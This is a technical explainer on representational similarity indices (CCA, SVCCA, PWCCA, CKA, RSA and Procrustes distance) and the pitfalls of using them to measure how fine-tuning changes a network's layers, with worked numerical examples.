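# Reliability of CKA, SVCCA and other similarity indices for measuring what fine-tuning changes

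## Comparing a layer before and after fine-tuning

A representational similarity index is a number that summarises how alike two neural-network layers are in their responses to the same inputs. Researchers use these indices to compare networks of different sizes, networks that began from different random weights and, very often, one network before and after fine-tuning. The best known are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and a family based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which includes SVCCA and PWCCA. Others include representational similarity analysis (RSA) and the Procrustes distance. When researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, they typically get one score per layer, close to 1 (no change) in the early layers and lower in the late ones. They usually interpret this to mean that fine-tuning left the early layers unchanged and altered the late ones.

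Developers train most current models in two stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and train on a very large general dataset. A language model learns at this stage to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In fine-tuning, they continue training the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as translation or medical questions. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA, or QLoRA when the model is stored in memory at reduced numerical precision) freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to selected weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 update trains 131,072.

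A transformer, the architecture of today's language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and outputs a new list of the same length. These numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is called a neuron here, though some researchers use that word only for units in a wider block inside the layer. BERT base, a small language model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

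### Collecting the representation matrix

To compare a layer before and after fine-tuning, a researcher runs both models on the same inputs and stores that layer's activations. Kornblith et al. (2019), who proposed CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write each model's activations as a matrix with n rows, one per example, and p columns, one per neuron. Let X be the matrix for the pretrained layer and Y the matrix for the fine-tuned layer. Each row of X must come from the same input as the corresponding row of Y.

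Researchers choose the inputs for the comparison, and their choices vary widely. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses 150 prompts. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026), which compares full fine-tuning with QLoRA, uses held-out test data from each training task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 10,000 samples of general text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Researchers can use test data from the task to check whether the model changed where training was meant to change it, and unrelated text to check whether it also changed elsewhere.

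A language model produces a list of activations for every token, so the researcher also has to choose what counts as an example. With 150 prompts of 100 tokens each, X has 150 rows if each prompt supplies one row and 15,000 if each token does. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 language models, keeps only the last input token. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) averages over the tokens of each input (mean pooling). The protein study keeps all tokens except padding, the filler that brings short inputs up to a common length. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), on models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, tries both the last token and the average. It notes that an average may capture information spread through the prompt but can dilute a signal, whereas the last token often holds what matters most for the next prediction. Two papers that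 both report "CKA at layer 20" may therefore have measured different things.

The last step is to center the columns. For each neuron, the researcher computes its mean activation over all n examples and subtracts it, separately in X and in Y. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as standard practice. If fine-tuning only adds the same vector to every example's activations, centering removes that vector, and an index computed on the centered matrices gives a perfect score. Such shifts occur in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* averages the activation change at each of the first few token positions and finds that this average alone reveals the topic of the fine-tuning data. If X and Y came from one of those positions, centering them would remove exactly that average change.

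Given these matrices, one can compare any two models that were run on the same inputs. The protein study compares the pretrained model with the fully fine-tuned one, the pretrained model with the QLoRA one, and the two fine-tuned models with each other, and repeats each comparison with three random seeds. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) saves the model after every pass through the fine-tuning data and compares each saved copy with the pretrained model, so the scores track drift over the course of fine-tuning.

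### Why neuron 5 has no fixed counterpart in another network

Comparing X and Y column by column, neuron 5 with neuron 5, doesn't work for two networks trained separately, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If you swap neurons 5 and 9 along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of 768 neurons has 768 factorial such orderings, and ordinary training favours none of them, so which neuron ends up as number 5 depends on the random starting weights.

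One could try to match up neurons between networks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random weights, and all four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accuracy. They then paired each neuron in one copy with the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most. In the first layer, many neurons had a near-perfect match, with correlations close to 1, but others had no good match, and the worst pairs correlated at around 0.3. They suggest that one network might devote six neurons to human faces and another only five, which would leave one neuron without a match even though both networks represent faces.

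Language models look worse on this test. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in random seed, over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in the other copies and subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of those copies' layers. In the medium-sized model, this difference exceeded their threshold of 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) argues that separate training runs often learn essentially the same features and differ mainly in the order of their neurons. That may be true of some layers, but on the GPT-2 evidence, chance differences between runs go beyond neuron order.

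Each example can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Rotating all the points together mixes the neurons, so that a new neuron 5 might be a blend of the old 5 and 9, but it leaves the distance between any two examples unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues argue that an index should return the same value after any rotation or reflection, and also after multiplying all activations by one constant. Reordering the neurons, whose numbering is arbitrary, is a special case of a rotation or reflection. Another of their reasons is that training on rotated activations leads to the same range of outcomes as training on the originals if the random starting weights favour no direction. A transformation that leaves an index unchanged is an invariance of that index, and the indices differ mainly in which invariances they have.

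### The shared starting point of fine-tuned models

This reasoning concerns networks that started from different random weights. A fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained model's weights, so its neuron 5 began as the pretrained neuron 5 and usually has not changed much since. Each entry of the matrix Y − X is therefore meaningful, and researchers can study the differences directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes several methods that do this.

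The evidence for this natural correspondence is good but limited. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an image model on clip-art pictures. Two fine-tuned copies were 178 apart in weight space, while two networks trained on the same pictures from random weights were 822 apart. Accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the weights of the two fine-tuned copies. Between networks trained from random weights, it collapsed in the middle, even when both had started from the same random weights. Pretraining seems to settle the network into one region of weight space, and fine-tuning seems to move it within that region.

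*Flash Interpretability* (2025) labels each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with the token it most promotes, and finds the same label in the base and instruction-tuned versions for 75.4 percent of neurons. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues recorded which neurons were active on medical articles in Llama, Qwen and Phi models. They found only small differences between each pretrained model and its fine-tuned variants, though for Llama the difference rose sharply in the last layers. Their measure is a somewhat generous test of similarity because it is an edit distance, which allows insertions and deletions and so never exceeds a position-by-position count of mismatches.

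The clearest evidence that neurons can change roles during fine-tuning comes from image models. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, tested whether each neuron's activations after fine-tuning still resembled its own earlier activations more than those of any other neuron. They did throughout the network on a dog-breed task whose classes already appeared in the pretraining data. On aircraft, cars and food, some neurons at every depth more closely resembled a different neuron, and the share that still matched themselves fell, if anything, with depth. This happened even though the training procedure penalised weights for moving away from their starting values. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can also end up different from one another. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*,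 fine-tuned BERT many times from identical pretrained weights and found separate clusters of models, with error rising on the straight line between clusters. The clusters also behaved differently on a test of whether one sentence implies another, where one cluster largely ignored word order.

Neurons correspond closely before and after fine-tuning in early layers and for tasks close to the pretraining data, and less closely elsewhere. Similarity indices were made invariant to rotation so that they could compare separately trained networks. When they compare a model with its fine-tuned copy, this invariance discards the information carried by the numbering of neurons. If fine-tuning swapped neurons 5 and 9 in one layer and left all later weights untouched, the model's output would generally change, but a rotation-invariant index would show no change in that layer.

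### Variance and principal components

A layer with only two neurons can be drawn as a scatter plot with one dot per example, neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. If the two neurons tend to rise and fall together, the dots form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction along the cloud's length, and the second is the direction at a right angle to it. The variance of a direction is the average squared distance of the dots from the centre, measured along that direction. If the standard deviation is 10 along the first component and 1 along the second, the variances are 100 and 1, and the first component accounts for 99 percent of the total.

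A layer with 768 neurons has up to 768 principal components, but Davari and colleagues note that in practice its activations fill far fewer dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues regard the directions along which activations vary most as meaningful. They plotted a set of small images on the first two principal components of a layer in two separately trained networks, and the two plots looked much alike.

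When 99 percent of the variance in a layer's activations lies along one direction, fine-tuning may well leave the activations unchanged along that direction and rearrange them along the others. An index that weights directions by their variance will then hardly move, while an index that counts every direction equally will fall a long way. Both describe the geometry correctly. Which one is useful depends on whether the low-variance directions held anything the model needs.

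### Probes, sensitivity and specificity

A researcher can test what information a layer holds by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the layer's representation matrix while the network stays frozen. The property might be whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. High accuracy means that a simple rule can extract the information from the layer, but not that the model uses it. Like the similarity indices, probes are largely insensitive to rotations of the layer, because the researcher trains a new classifier for each matrix. The network's own next layer is not refitted in this way, so a rotation that barely affects the probe's accuracy could still change the network's output.

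Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used probes to evaluate similarity indices. They argue that an index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, and measured the effect on both the probe and the index. They counted the damage as detected only when the index gave a larger distance than it did between two BERT models that differed only in random seed. CKA did so only after they had removed 97 percent of the components, by which time the probe's accuracy on movie-review sentiment had dropped from 80 to 63 percent (chance is 50 percent).

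To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared corresponding layers of two BERT models that differed only in random seed, expecting them to be similar. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. A researcher who relied on CKA could therefore miss real damage, while one who relied on PWCCA could mistake seed noise for a large effect. Ding and colleagues admit that both expectations are partly intuition, and some networks that differ only in seed behave differently on unfamiliar data. The specificity test is also somewhat less relevant to fine-tuning, because a shared starting point removes much of the variation that seeds produce.

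Suppose a plot for a fine-tuned language model shows a similarity of 0.98 at layer 4 and 0.6 at layer 30. These values don't establish that layer 4 is intact or that the new skill sits in layer 30. A score of 0.98 is compatible with a large change in directions of small variance, or with a constant shift that centering removed. A score of 0.6 means little without a baseline from the same index, on the same inputs and choice of tokens, for a comparison where nothing of consequence happened. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* finds its largest drop at the third-to-last layer and reproduces it across paraphrased prompts and three training seeds, but still labels the result correlational. It treats the layer as a candidate location for the change, not a proven cause. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*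 (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for that caution. In four language models, the layers that changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones on which performance at the new task most depended.

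## Canonical correlation analysis, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, relates two sets of measurements of the same subjects. In a fine-tuning comparison, the subjects are the n examples and the two sets of measurements are the columns of X and Y. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced CCA to the study of deep networks in *SVCCA*. To follow learning over time, they compared each layer at many points during training with the layers of the finished network. A comparison before and after fine-tuning likewise compares one network at two points in its training.

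### Pairs of directions and their correlations

Let w be a list of p weights, one for each neuron in X. Multiplying X by w gives a column of n numbers, Xw, containing the weighted sum of activations for each example. This column is like the activations of one new neuron that blends the old ones. A second list of weights, v, does the same for Y.

CCA first finds the weights w₁ and v₁ that maximize the correlation between Xw₁ and Yv₁. This maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The second pair of weights, w₂ and v₂, also maximizes the correlation, giving ρ₂, but Xw₂ must be uncorrelated with Xw₁, and Yv₂ with Yv₁. Without that condition, the second pair would repeat the first. Continuing this process gives p pairs, whose correlations lie between 0 and 1 and never increase from one pair to the next.

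A program can find all the pairs at once. It replaces the columns of X with p perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space, giving a matrix Q_X, and does the same for Y to get Q_Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. (A singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a size, its singular value.) Because every column now has length 1, a direction along which the examples vary a lot counts as much as one along which they hardly vary.

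Researchers average the p correlations or their squares to get a single score. For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons and fine-tuning changes only the second. If the second neuron's new activations have a correlation of 0.6 with its old ones and 0 with the first neuron's, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6, so the mean is 0.8 and the mean square is 0.68. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists both averages as standard choices, so a score labelled only "CCA" is ambiguous.

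### SVCCA

Kornblith and colleagues note that directions with almost no variance make plain CCA numerically unstable, since a tiny change in the activations can greatly alter the rescaled columns. Such directions also count in full towards the average correlation, even if the network doesn't use them. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 neurons, Raghu and colleagues kept only the top 25 directions, and accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. An average over all 512 correlations would mostly describe directions that the classifier can do without.

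Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), removes the low-variance directions first:

1. Center the columns of X and Y.
2. Compute the SVD of each matrix, which gives its principal components and their singular values.
3. In each matrix, keep the largest components until they account for 99 percent of the variance, and drop the rest.
4. Run CCA on the two reduced matrices.
5. Average the correlations. If X kept 60 components and Y kept 75, there are 60 of them.

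*SVCCA* defines its 99 percent rule in two ways. The main text uses variance, but the formula in the appendix adds up singular values, and variance is proportional to their squares. For the long, thin cloud of dots described earlier, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the variance rule keeps only the first component. That component holds 91 percent of the summed singular values, so the appendix formula keeps both.

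The average in the last step can also hide a change. Raghu and colleagues motivate the SVD with three layers. Layer A has 50 directions, layer B has the same 50 plus 150 of noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful ones. CCA finds the same correlations between A and B as between A and C. If the noise has little variance, the SVD trims B to 50 directions and leaves C with 200. But the averaged score for A and C is still 1, the same as for A and B, because A and C have 50 correlations, all equal to 1. So if fine-tuning preserved every old direction in a layer and added strong new ones, SVCCA would return a perfect score. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many components the SVD kept from each matrix.

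Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare every layer of two image classifiers, at many training steps, with every layer of the finished network. Except at the very top, layers nearer the input settled into their final form earlier. They then froze the layers in that order partway through training, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. Google's 2018 code release, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks*, describes the evidence for this procedure as preliminary.

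### PWCCA

A cutoff counts each direction fully or not at all. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives each pair a weight instead. The researchers had compared layers throughout training with their final state and found that many canonical correlations were still changing well after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that had settled least kept drifting. They concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise.

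Write hᵢ for the column Xwᵢ, rescaled to length 1, and xⱼ for the activations of neuron j over all examples. The weight of pair i is

αᵢ = |hᵢ·x₁| + |hᵢ·x₂| + … + |hᵢ·xₚ|

and the index is

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₚρₚ) / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₚ).

The product hᵢ·xⱼ is large when neuron j varies a lot and is strongly correlated with hᵢ, so directions that account for much of the layer's activity get large weights. In the earlier example with correlations of 1 and 0.6, if neuron 1 has a standard deviation of 10 and neuron 2 has a standard deviation of 1, the weights are in the ratio 10 to 1 and PWCCA is 0.96, compared with a plain mean of 0.8.

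Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 examples. Some directions held a signal common to both layers, and the rest held weaker, independent noise. As the share of signal directions shrank, mean CCA increasingly understated the similarity, while PWCCA stayed nearly level and SVCCA fell between the two. The choice of index also matters for real networks. notebook.community's *Introduction*, a tutorial for the released code, compares two networks trained separately to read handwritten digits. For a layer of 500 neurons and 10,000 images, mean CCA is 0.41, SVCCA with 20 components is 0.73 and PWCCA is 0.72. Random data of the same shape score 0.19, 0.04 and 0.19.

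PWCCA takes its weights from one of the two layers, so swapping X and Y can change the score. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), which uses PWCCA because it needs no cutoff, notes that the original code takes the weights from the layer with fewer dimensions. That rule can't choose between a pretrained layer and its fine-tuned copy, which have the same width, so researchers should state which one supplied the weights. Kornblith and colleagues prove that, with weights from X, squaring the dot products and correlations in the formula gives the fraction of the variance in X that a linear regression on Y can explain. With weights from the pretrained layer, PWCCA therefore measures roughly how much of that layer one can recover from the fine-tuned one, and it shows little of what fine-tuning added.

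The formula for the PWCCA weights also varies. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines the weight as the sum of the absolute entries of hᵢ and attributes this definition to the original implementation. If every hᵢ has length 1, that sum doesn't measure how much of the layer the direction accounts for.

### Invariance to invertible linear maps

Multiplying X by an invertible p × p matrix A doesn't change the canonical correlations, because the columns of XA span the same space as the columns of X, and CCA depends only on that space. Such a matrix can rotate the activations, and it can stretch some directions and shrink others by any nonzero factor.

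Raghu and colleagues wanted invariance to invertible linear transformations because the next layer can compensate for them. That layer begins by multiplying X by its weights W, so if X becomes XA and W becomes A⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the network computes exactly what it did before. Morcos and colleagues add the example of a toy recurrent network in which a fixed matrix rotates the state at every step. The early and late states are equivalent under CCA, although they differ by ordinary distance measures. But this example requires only invariance to rotation, which other indices have without also being invariant to stretching.

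Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but object that some such maps affect training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, so stretching the activations changes what a network learns. Scale also carries information, because the large principal components, which separately trained networks tend to share, largely determine the distances between examples. An index that ignores scale scores two networks that match only in their large components the same as two that match only in their small ones. In translation transformers, they found differences in scale between two kinds of sublayer that were consistent across networks. CKA detected these differences, whereas CCA gave identical scores before and after the step that rescaled the activations.

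The case is even weaker for a fine-tuned model, and the objection about swapped neurons applies here too. If fine-tuning stretched one direction tenfold without adjusting the later weights to match, CCA would still return 1.

### Layers with at least as many neurons as examples

The same invariance leads to a hard limit, which Kornblith and colleagues proved. Let X and Y have n rows and p columns, with p at least as large as n, and let the rows of each be linearly independent, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Some invertible matrix then turns X into Y exactly:

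1. Add p − n rows to X, chosen so that all p rows are linearly independent. The result, X′, is square and invertible.
2. Extend Y in the same way to get Y′.
3. Let A be X′⁻¹Y′. As a product of two invertible matrices, A is invertible.
4. Now X′A = Y′. The top n rows of this equation read XA = Y.

An index with this invariance must give X and XA the same score against any third matrix Z. Since Y = XA, X and Y get the same score against Z, whatever X and Y contain. If Z is the pretrained layer X, the fine-tuned layer Y gets the same score as X compared with itself, even if Y is random noise.

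Centering lowers the threshold by one. The entries of each centered column sum to zero, so with n examples at most n − 1 columns can be linearly independent, and the same proof works in this (n − 1)-dimensional space.

Suppose CCA compares a layer of 4,096 neurons before and after fine-tuning, using activations from 1,000 sentences with one row per sentence. Unless some rows are redundant, the centered activations of both versions span the same 999-dimensional space, so all 999 canonical correlations equal 1. Code that averages these correlations returns 1, and code that divides their sum by the number of neurons returns 0.24, regardless of what the layers represent.

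Adding a few thousand sentences doesn't solve the problem. Two p-dimensional spaces inside a space of n − 1 dimensions must share at least 2p − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension adds a correlation of 1. With 5,000 sentences, at least 3,193 of the 4,096 correlations equal 1, so the mean is at least 0.78 for any two layers whose neurons are linearly independent, even if the layers are unrelated. notebook.community recommends 5 to 10 times as many examples as neurons, or roughly 20,000 to 41,000 for this layer.

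### Use on present language models

Stretching or even rotating the activations changes PWCCA's weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover PWCCA. The index still fails, because the correlations all equal 1 and so does their weighted average. A researcher who keeps only the last token of a few hundred prompts can't learn anything from PWCCA about a layer with thousands of neurons. Treating every token as an example helps. Kornblith and colleagues got 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences this way, and the CCA-based indices then identified corresponding transformer layers about as well as CKA did.

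SVCCA can avoid the limit because its cutoff removes columns before CCA runs, but only if few components survive. If each layer needs 600 components to reach 99 percent of the variance over 1,000 sentences, at least 201 of the 600 correlations equal 1 regardless of content. If one direction holds 99 percent of the variance, SVCCA compares only that direction. The cutoff also makes SVCCA only partly invariant to linear maps. In the image classifiers of Raghu and colleagues, layers that only normalised the previous layer scored slightly below 1 against it, because rescaling had changed which directions made up the 99 percent.

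*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), a study of vision and language models, reduces each representation to 10 dimensions before SVCCA and to 50 before CCA. This makes the calculation possible with far fewer examples, but the score then describes only a small part of a wide layer. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), a study of reasoning performance, describes the usual 99 percent cutoff but replaces the mean with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations, where z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.55 and one of 0.99 contributes 2.65. The contribution grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, so the sum has no fixed maximum. It also tends to grow with the number of components kept. This would be a particular problem for a lightly fine-tuned model, which has many correlations close to 1.

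Another option is to add a constant to the variance of each direction before computing the correlations, which reduces the influence of low-variance directions without a cutoff. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, a constant of zero gives the mean squared CCA correlation, and that the index approaches linear CKA as the constant grows. They proposed CKA rather than an intermediate value because choosing the constant takes extra computation and makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

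## Centered kernel alignment, representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance

CCA compares two layers by finding directions in their activations that correlate with each other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compare how similar the examples are to one another in each layer. If two prompts have similar activations in the pretrained layer and very different ones in the fine-tuned layer, both indices tend to fall, whichever neurons are responsible. Procrustes distance measures how far apart the activations themselves are after one layer is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible.

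Suppose a layer with two neurons has activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on four examples, and fine-tuning silences the second neuron, so that the activations become (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). CCA finds one canonical correlation, equal to 1, because the first neuron hasn't changed, and SVCCA also gives a perfect score. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all detect the loss of the second neuron.

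### Linear CKA

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of each layer, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K in row i and column j is the inner product of the activations for examples i and j: multiply them neuron by neuron and add up.
2. Center both matrices by subtracting the mean of each row and then the mean of each column. If the columns of X and Y are already centered, this changes nothing.
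3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent.
4. Normalise, because HSIC grows when one multiplies the activations by a constant:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

In the four-example layer, the products of matching entries in K and L add up to 16. The squared entries of K add up to 32 and those of L to 16, so CKA is 16/√(32 × 16), or 0.71.

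Kornblith and colleagues also give a form that needs no Gram matrices. Write ‖A‖ for the Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then, for centered X and Y,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

The two forms agree because moving the last factor of a matrix product to the front leaves its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, unchanged. The sum of products in step 3 is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which therefore equals tr(YᵀXXᵀY), the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. By the same argument, the sums of squared entries of K and L are ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖². The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. In the example, the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 4, ‖XᵀX‖ is √32 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 4, which again gives 4² / (√32 × 4) ≈ 0.71.

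Each entry of YᵀX is, up to a constant, the covariance between one fine-tuned neuron and one pretrained neuron. CKA, which measures how closely the two models agree about the similarity of pairs of examples, is therefore also a normalised sum of squared covariances between neurons.

The forms differ in how much memory they need. With the 75,804 tokens that Kornblith and colleagues used for their translation models, each Gram matrix has 5.7 billion entries, about 23 gigabytes in single precision. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, YᵀX has 16.8 million entries, and a program can build it up batch by batch. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, instead averaged HSIC over batches of 256 examples, using an estimator that corrects the upward bias of the standard formula in small samples.

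Rotating a layer's activations by a matrix Q leaves CKA unchanged, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Stretching one direction more than another does change it, so the theorem that makes CCA uninformative in wide layers doesn't apply. Kornblith and colleagues tested the indices on ten small image classifiers trained from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they picked the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, PWCCA 11.1 percent, and the best of the other CCA variants 15.1 percent. This is strong evidence that CKA can tell whole layers apart, but the test doesn't show whether CKA can measure how much fine-tuning has changed a layer.

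### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

A kernel is a rule that takes two examples and returns a similarity. Linear CKA uses the inner product. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel uses the distance d between the two examples' activations:

k = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Pairs at distances of σ, 2σ and 3σ score 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. One must now center the two similarity matrices, and the remaining steps are the same as before.

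Kornblith and colleagues set σ as a fraction of the median distance between examples, so that multiplying all activations by a constant has no effect. At a fraction of 0.2, a pair at the median distance has a kernel value k of about 0.000004, so only near neighbours influence the index. At 0.8, the same pair has a value of 0.46, so most pairs count. As σ grows very large, k approaches 1 − d²/2σ². Centering a table of squared distances gives the centered linear Gram matrix times a constant, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA.

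"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" reports that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and it uses the linear kernel by default, as do most later studies. The kernels differed more in its tests on translation transformers. With activations taken after the residual connection, where a transformer adds a layer's input back to its output, linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 73.6 percent of the time. RBF CKA did so 98.1 percent of the time when the bandwidth was 0.4 times the median distance between examples, but only 76.2 percent of the time when it was 0.2 times that distance. A score labelled "RBF CKA" is therefore hard to interpret without the bandwidth.

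### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed RSA in 2008 for comparing brain recordings. To compare activity in two brains directly, researchers must first match the measuring points in one to those in the other. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method, explains that comparing tables of dissimilarities removes this need.

For each model, the researcher chooses a measure of distance and fills in an n × n table with the distance between the activations of every pair of examples. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls this table a representational dissimilarity matrix. It is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal carry information. With 150 prompts, that is 11,175 numbers per model. The RSA score is the correlation between the two models' lists of these entries.

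In the four-example layer, the Euclidean distances for the six pairs of examples are 2, 2, 2.8, 2.8, 2 and 2 before fine-tuning, and 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 afterwards. The correlation between the two lists is 0.5.

The researcher chooses both a distance between examples and a correlation between the two lists of distances, and each choice affects what the score means. For the distance, the 2008 proposal used 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two examples' activations across neurons. This subtracts each example's mean activation, which a rotation can change. For example, turning (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.4, 0), which lowers the mean from 1 to 0.7. RSA with this distance therefore isn't invariant to rotation, whereas RSA with Euclidean distance is. To compare the two lists, the 2008 proposal used Spearman correlation, which replaces the distances with their ranks. If fine-tuning changes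 the distances but not their order, Spearman RSA stays at 1, while Pearson RSA generally falls.

RSA is exactly equal to linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centers the rows and columns of each distance table, and correlates all n² entries. The squared distance between examples i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centering removes both and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses this equivalence to extend its CKA results to centered RSA. Ordinary RSA omits the diagonal and subtracts a single overall mean, which is why the example scores 0.5 by RSA, even with squared distances, and 0.71 by CKA.

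How much the choice of index matters depends on the data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain activity during scene perception, repeated its analysis with different indices. Scores for the brain regions under Pearson RSA correlated at 0.99 with those under Spearman RSA and at 0.91 with those under CKA, which rated some visual areas higher and others lower. The choice between Pearson and Spearman therefore made little difference here, but one set of brain recordings is weak evidence of how the indices behave on a lightly fine-tuned language model.

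### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance between X and Y is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all matrices Q that rotate or reflect the activations. Peter Schönemann found the best Q in 1966. Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

so the best Q is the one that makes the trace largest:

1. Compute the SVD XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σₚ (not to be confused with the bandwidth above).
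2. Let Z = VᵀQU. Then tr(XᵀYQ) = σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + … + σₚZₚₚ.
3. Z is a product of rotations or reflections, so it is one too, and none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which happens when Q = VUᵀ.

The maximum is the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm and written ‖XᵀY‖∗. Hence

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

Researchers usually divide X and Y by their Frobenius norms first, so that an overall change of scale has no effect. The squared distance is then 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, which ranges from 0 for layers that match after a rotation to 2 for layers with no covariance. In the four-example layer, the normalised nuclear norm is 0.71, which gives a squared distance of 0.59 and a distance of 0.77.

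CKA adds up the squares of the same singular values, which gives the largest ones more influence. In the previous section's example of two neurons with standard deviations of 10 and 1, mean CCA was 0.8 and PWCCA 0.96. Linear CKA is 0.9999, and the Procrustes distance is 0.09.

Papers on fine-tuning define Procrustes distance in different ways. Ding and colleagues use the squared distance between activations scaled to unit norm. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which measures change at seven depths on 290 inputs, takes the square root and reports 1 − CKA beside it. A squared distance of 0.04 is the same change as an unsquared distance of 0.2. *PEFT-Arena* (2026), a comparison of methods for fine-tuning small numbers of weights, divides the unnormalised distance by the norm of the base model's activations. If fine-tuning doubled every activation, this version would be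 1, while the unit-norm versions would be 0. Swapping the two models would change its value to 0.5.

### Base, checkpoint and final model

Developers often save checkpoints, copies of the model partway through fine-tuning. They may then want to know whether most of the change from the base model to the final model came before or after a checkpoint. Adding and comparing the distances for the two stages makes sense only if the measure obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from base to final can't exceed the distance from base to checkpoint plus the distance from checkpoint to final.

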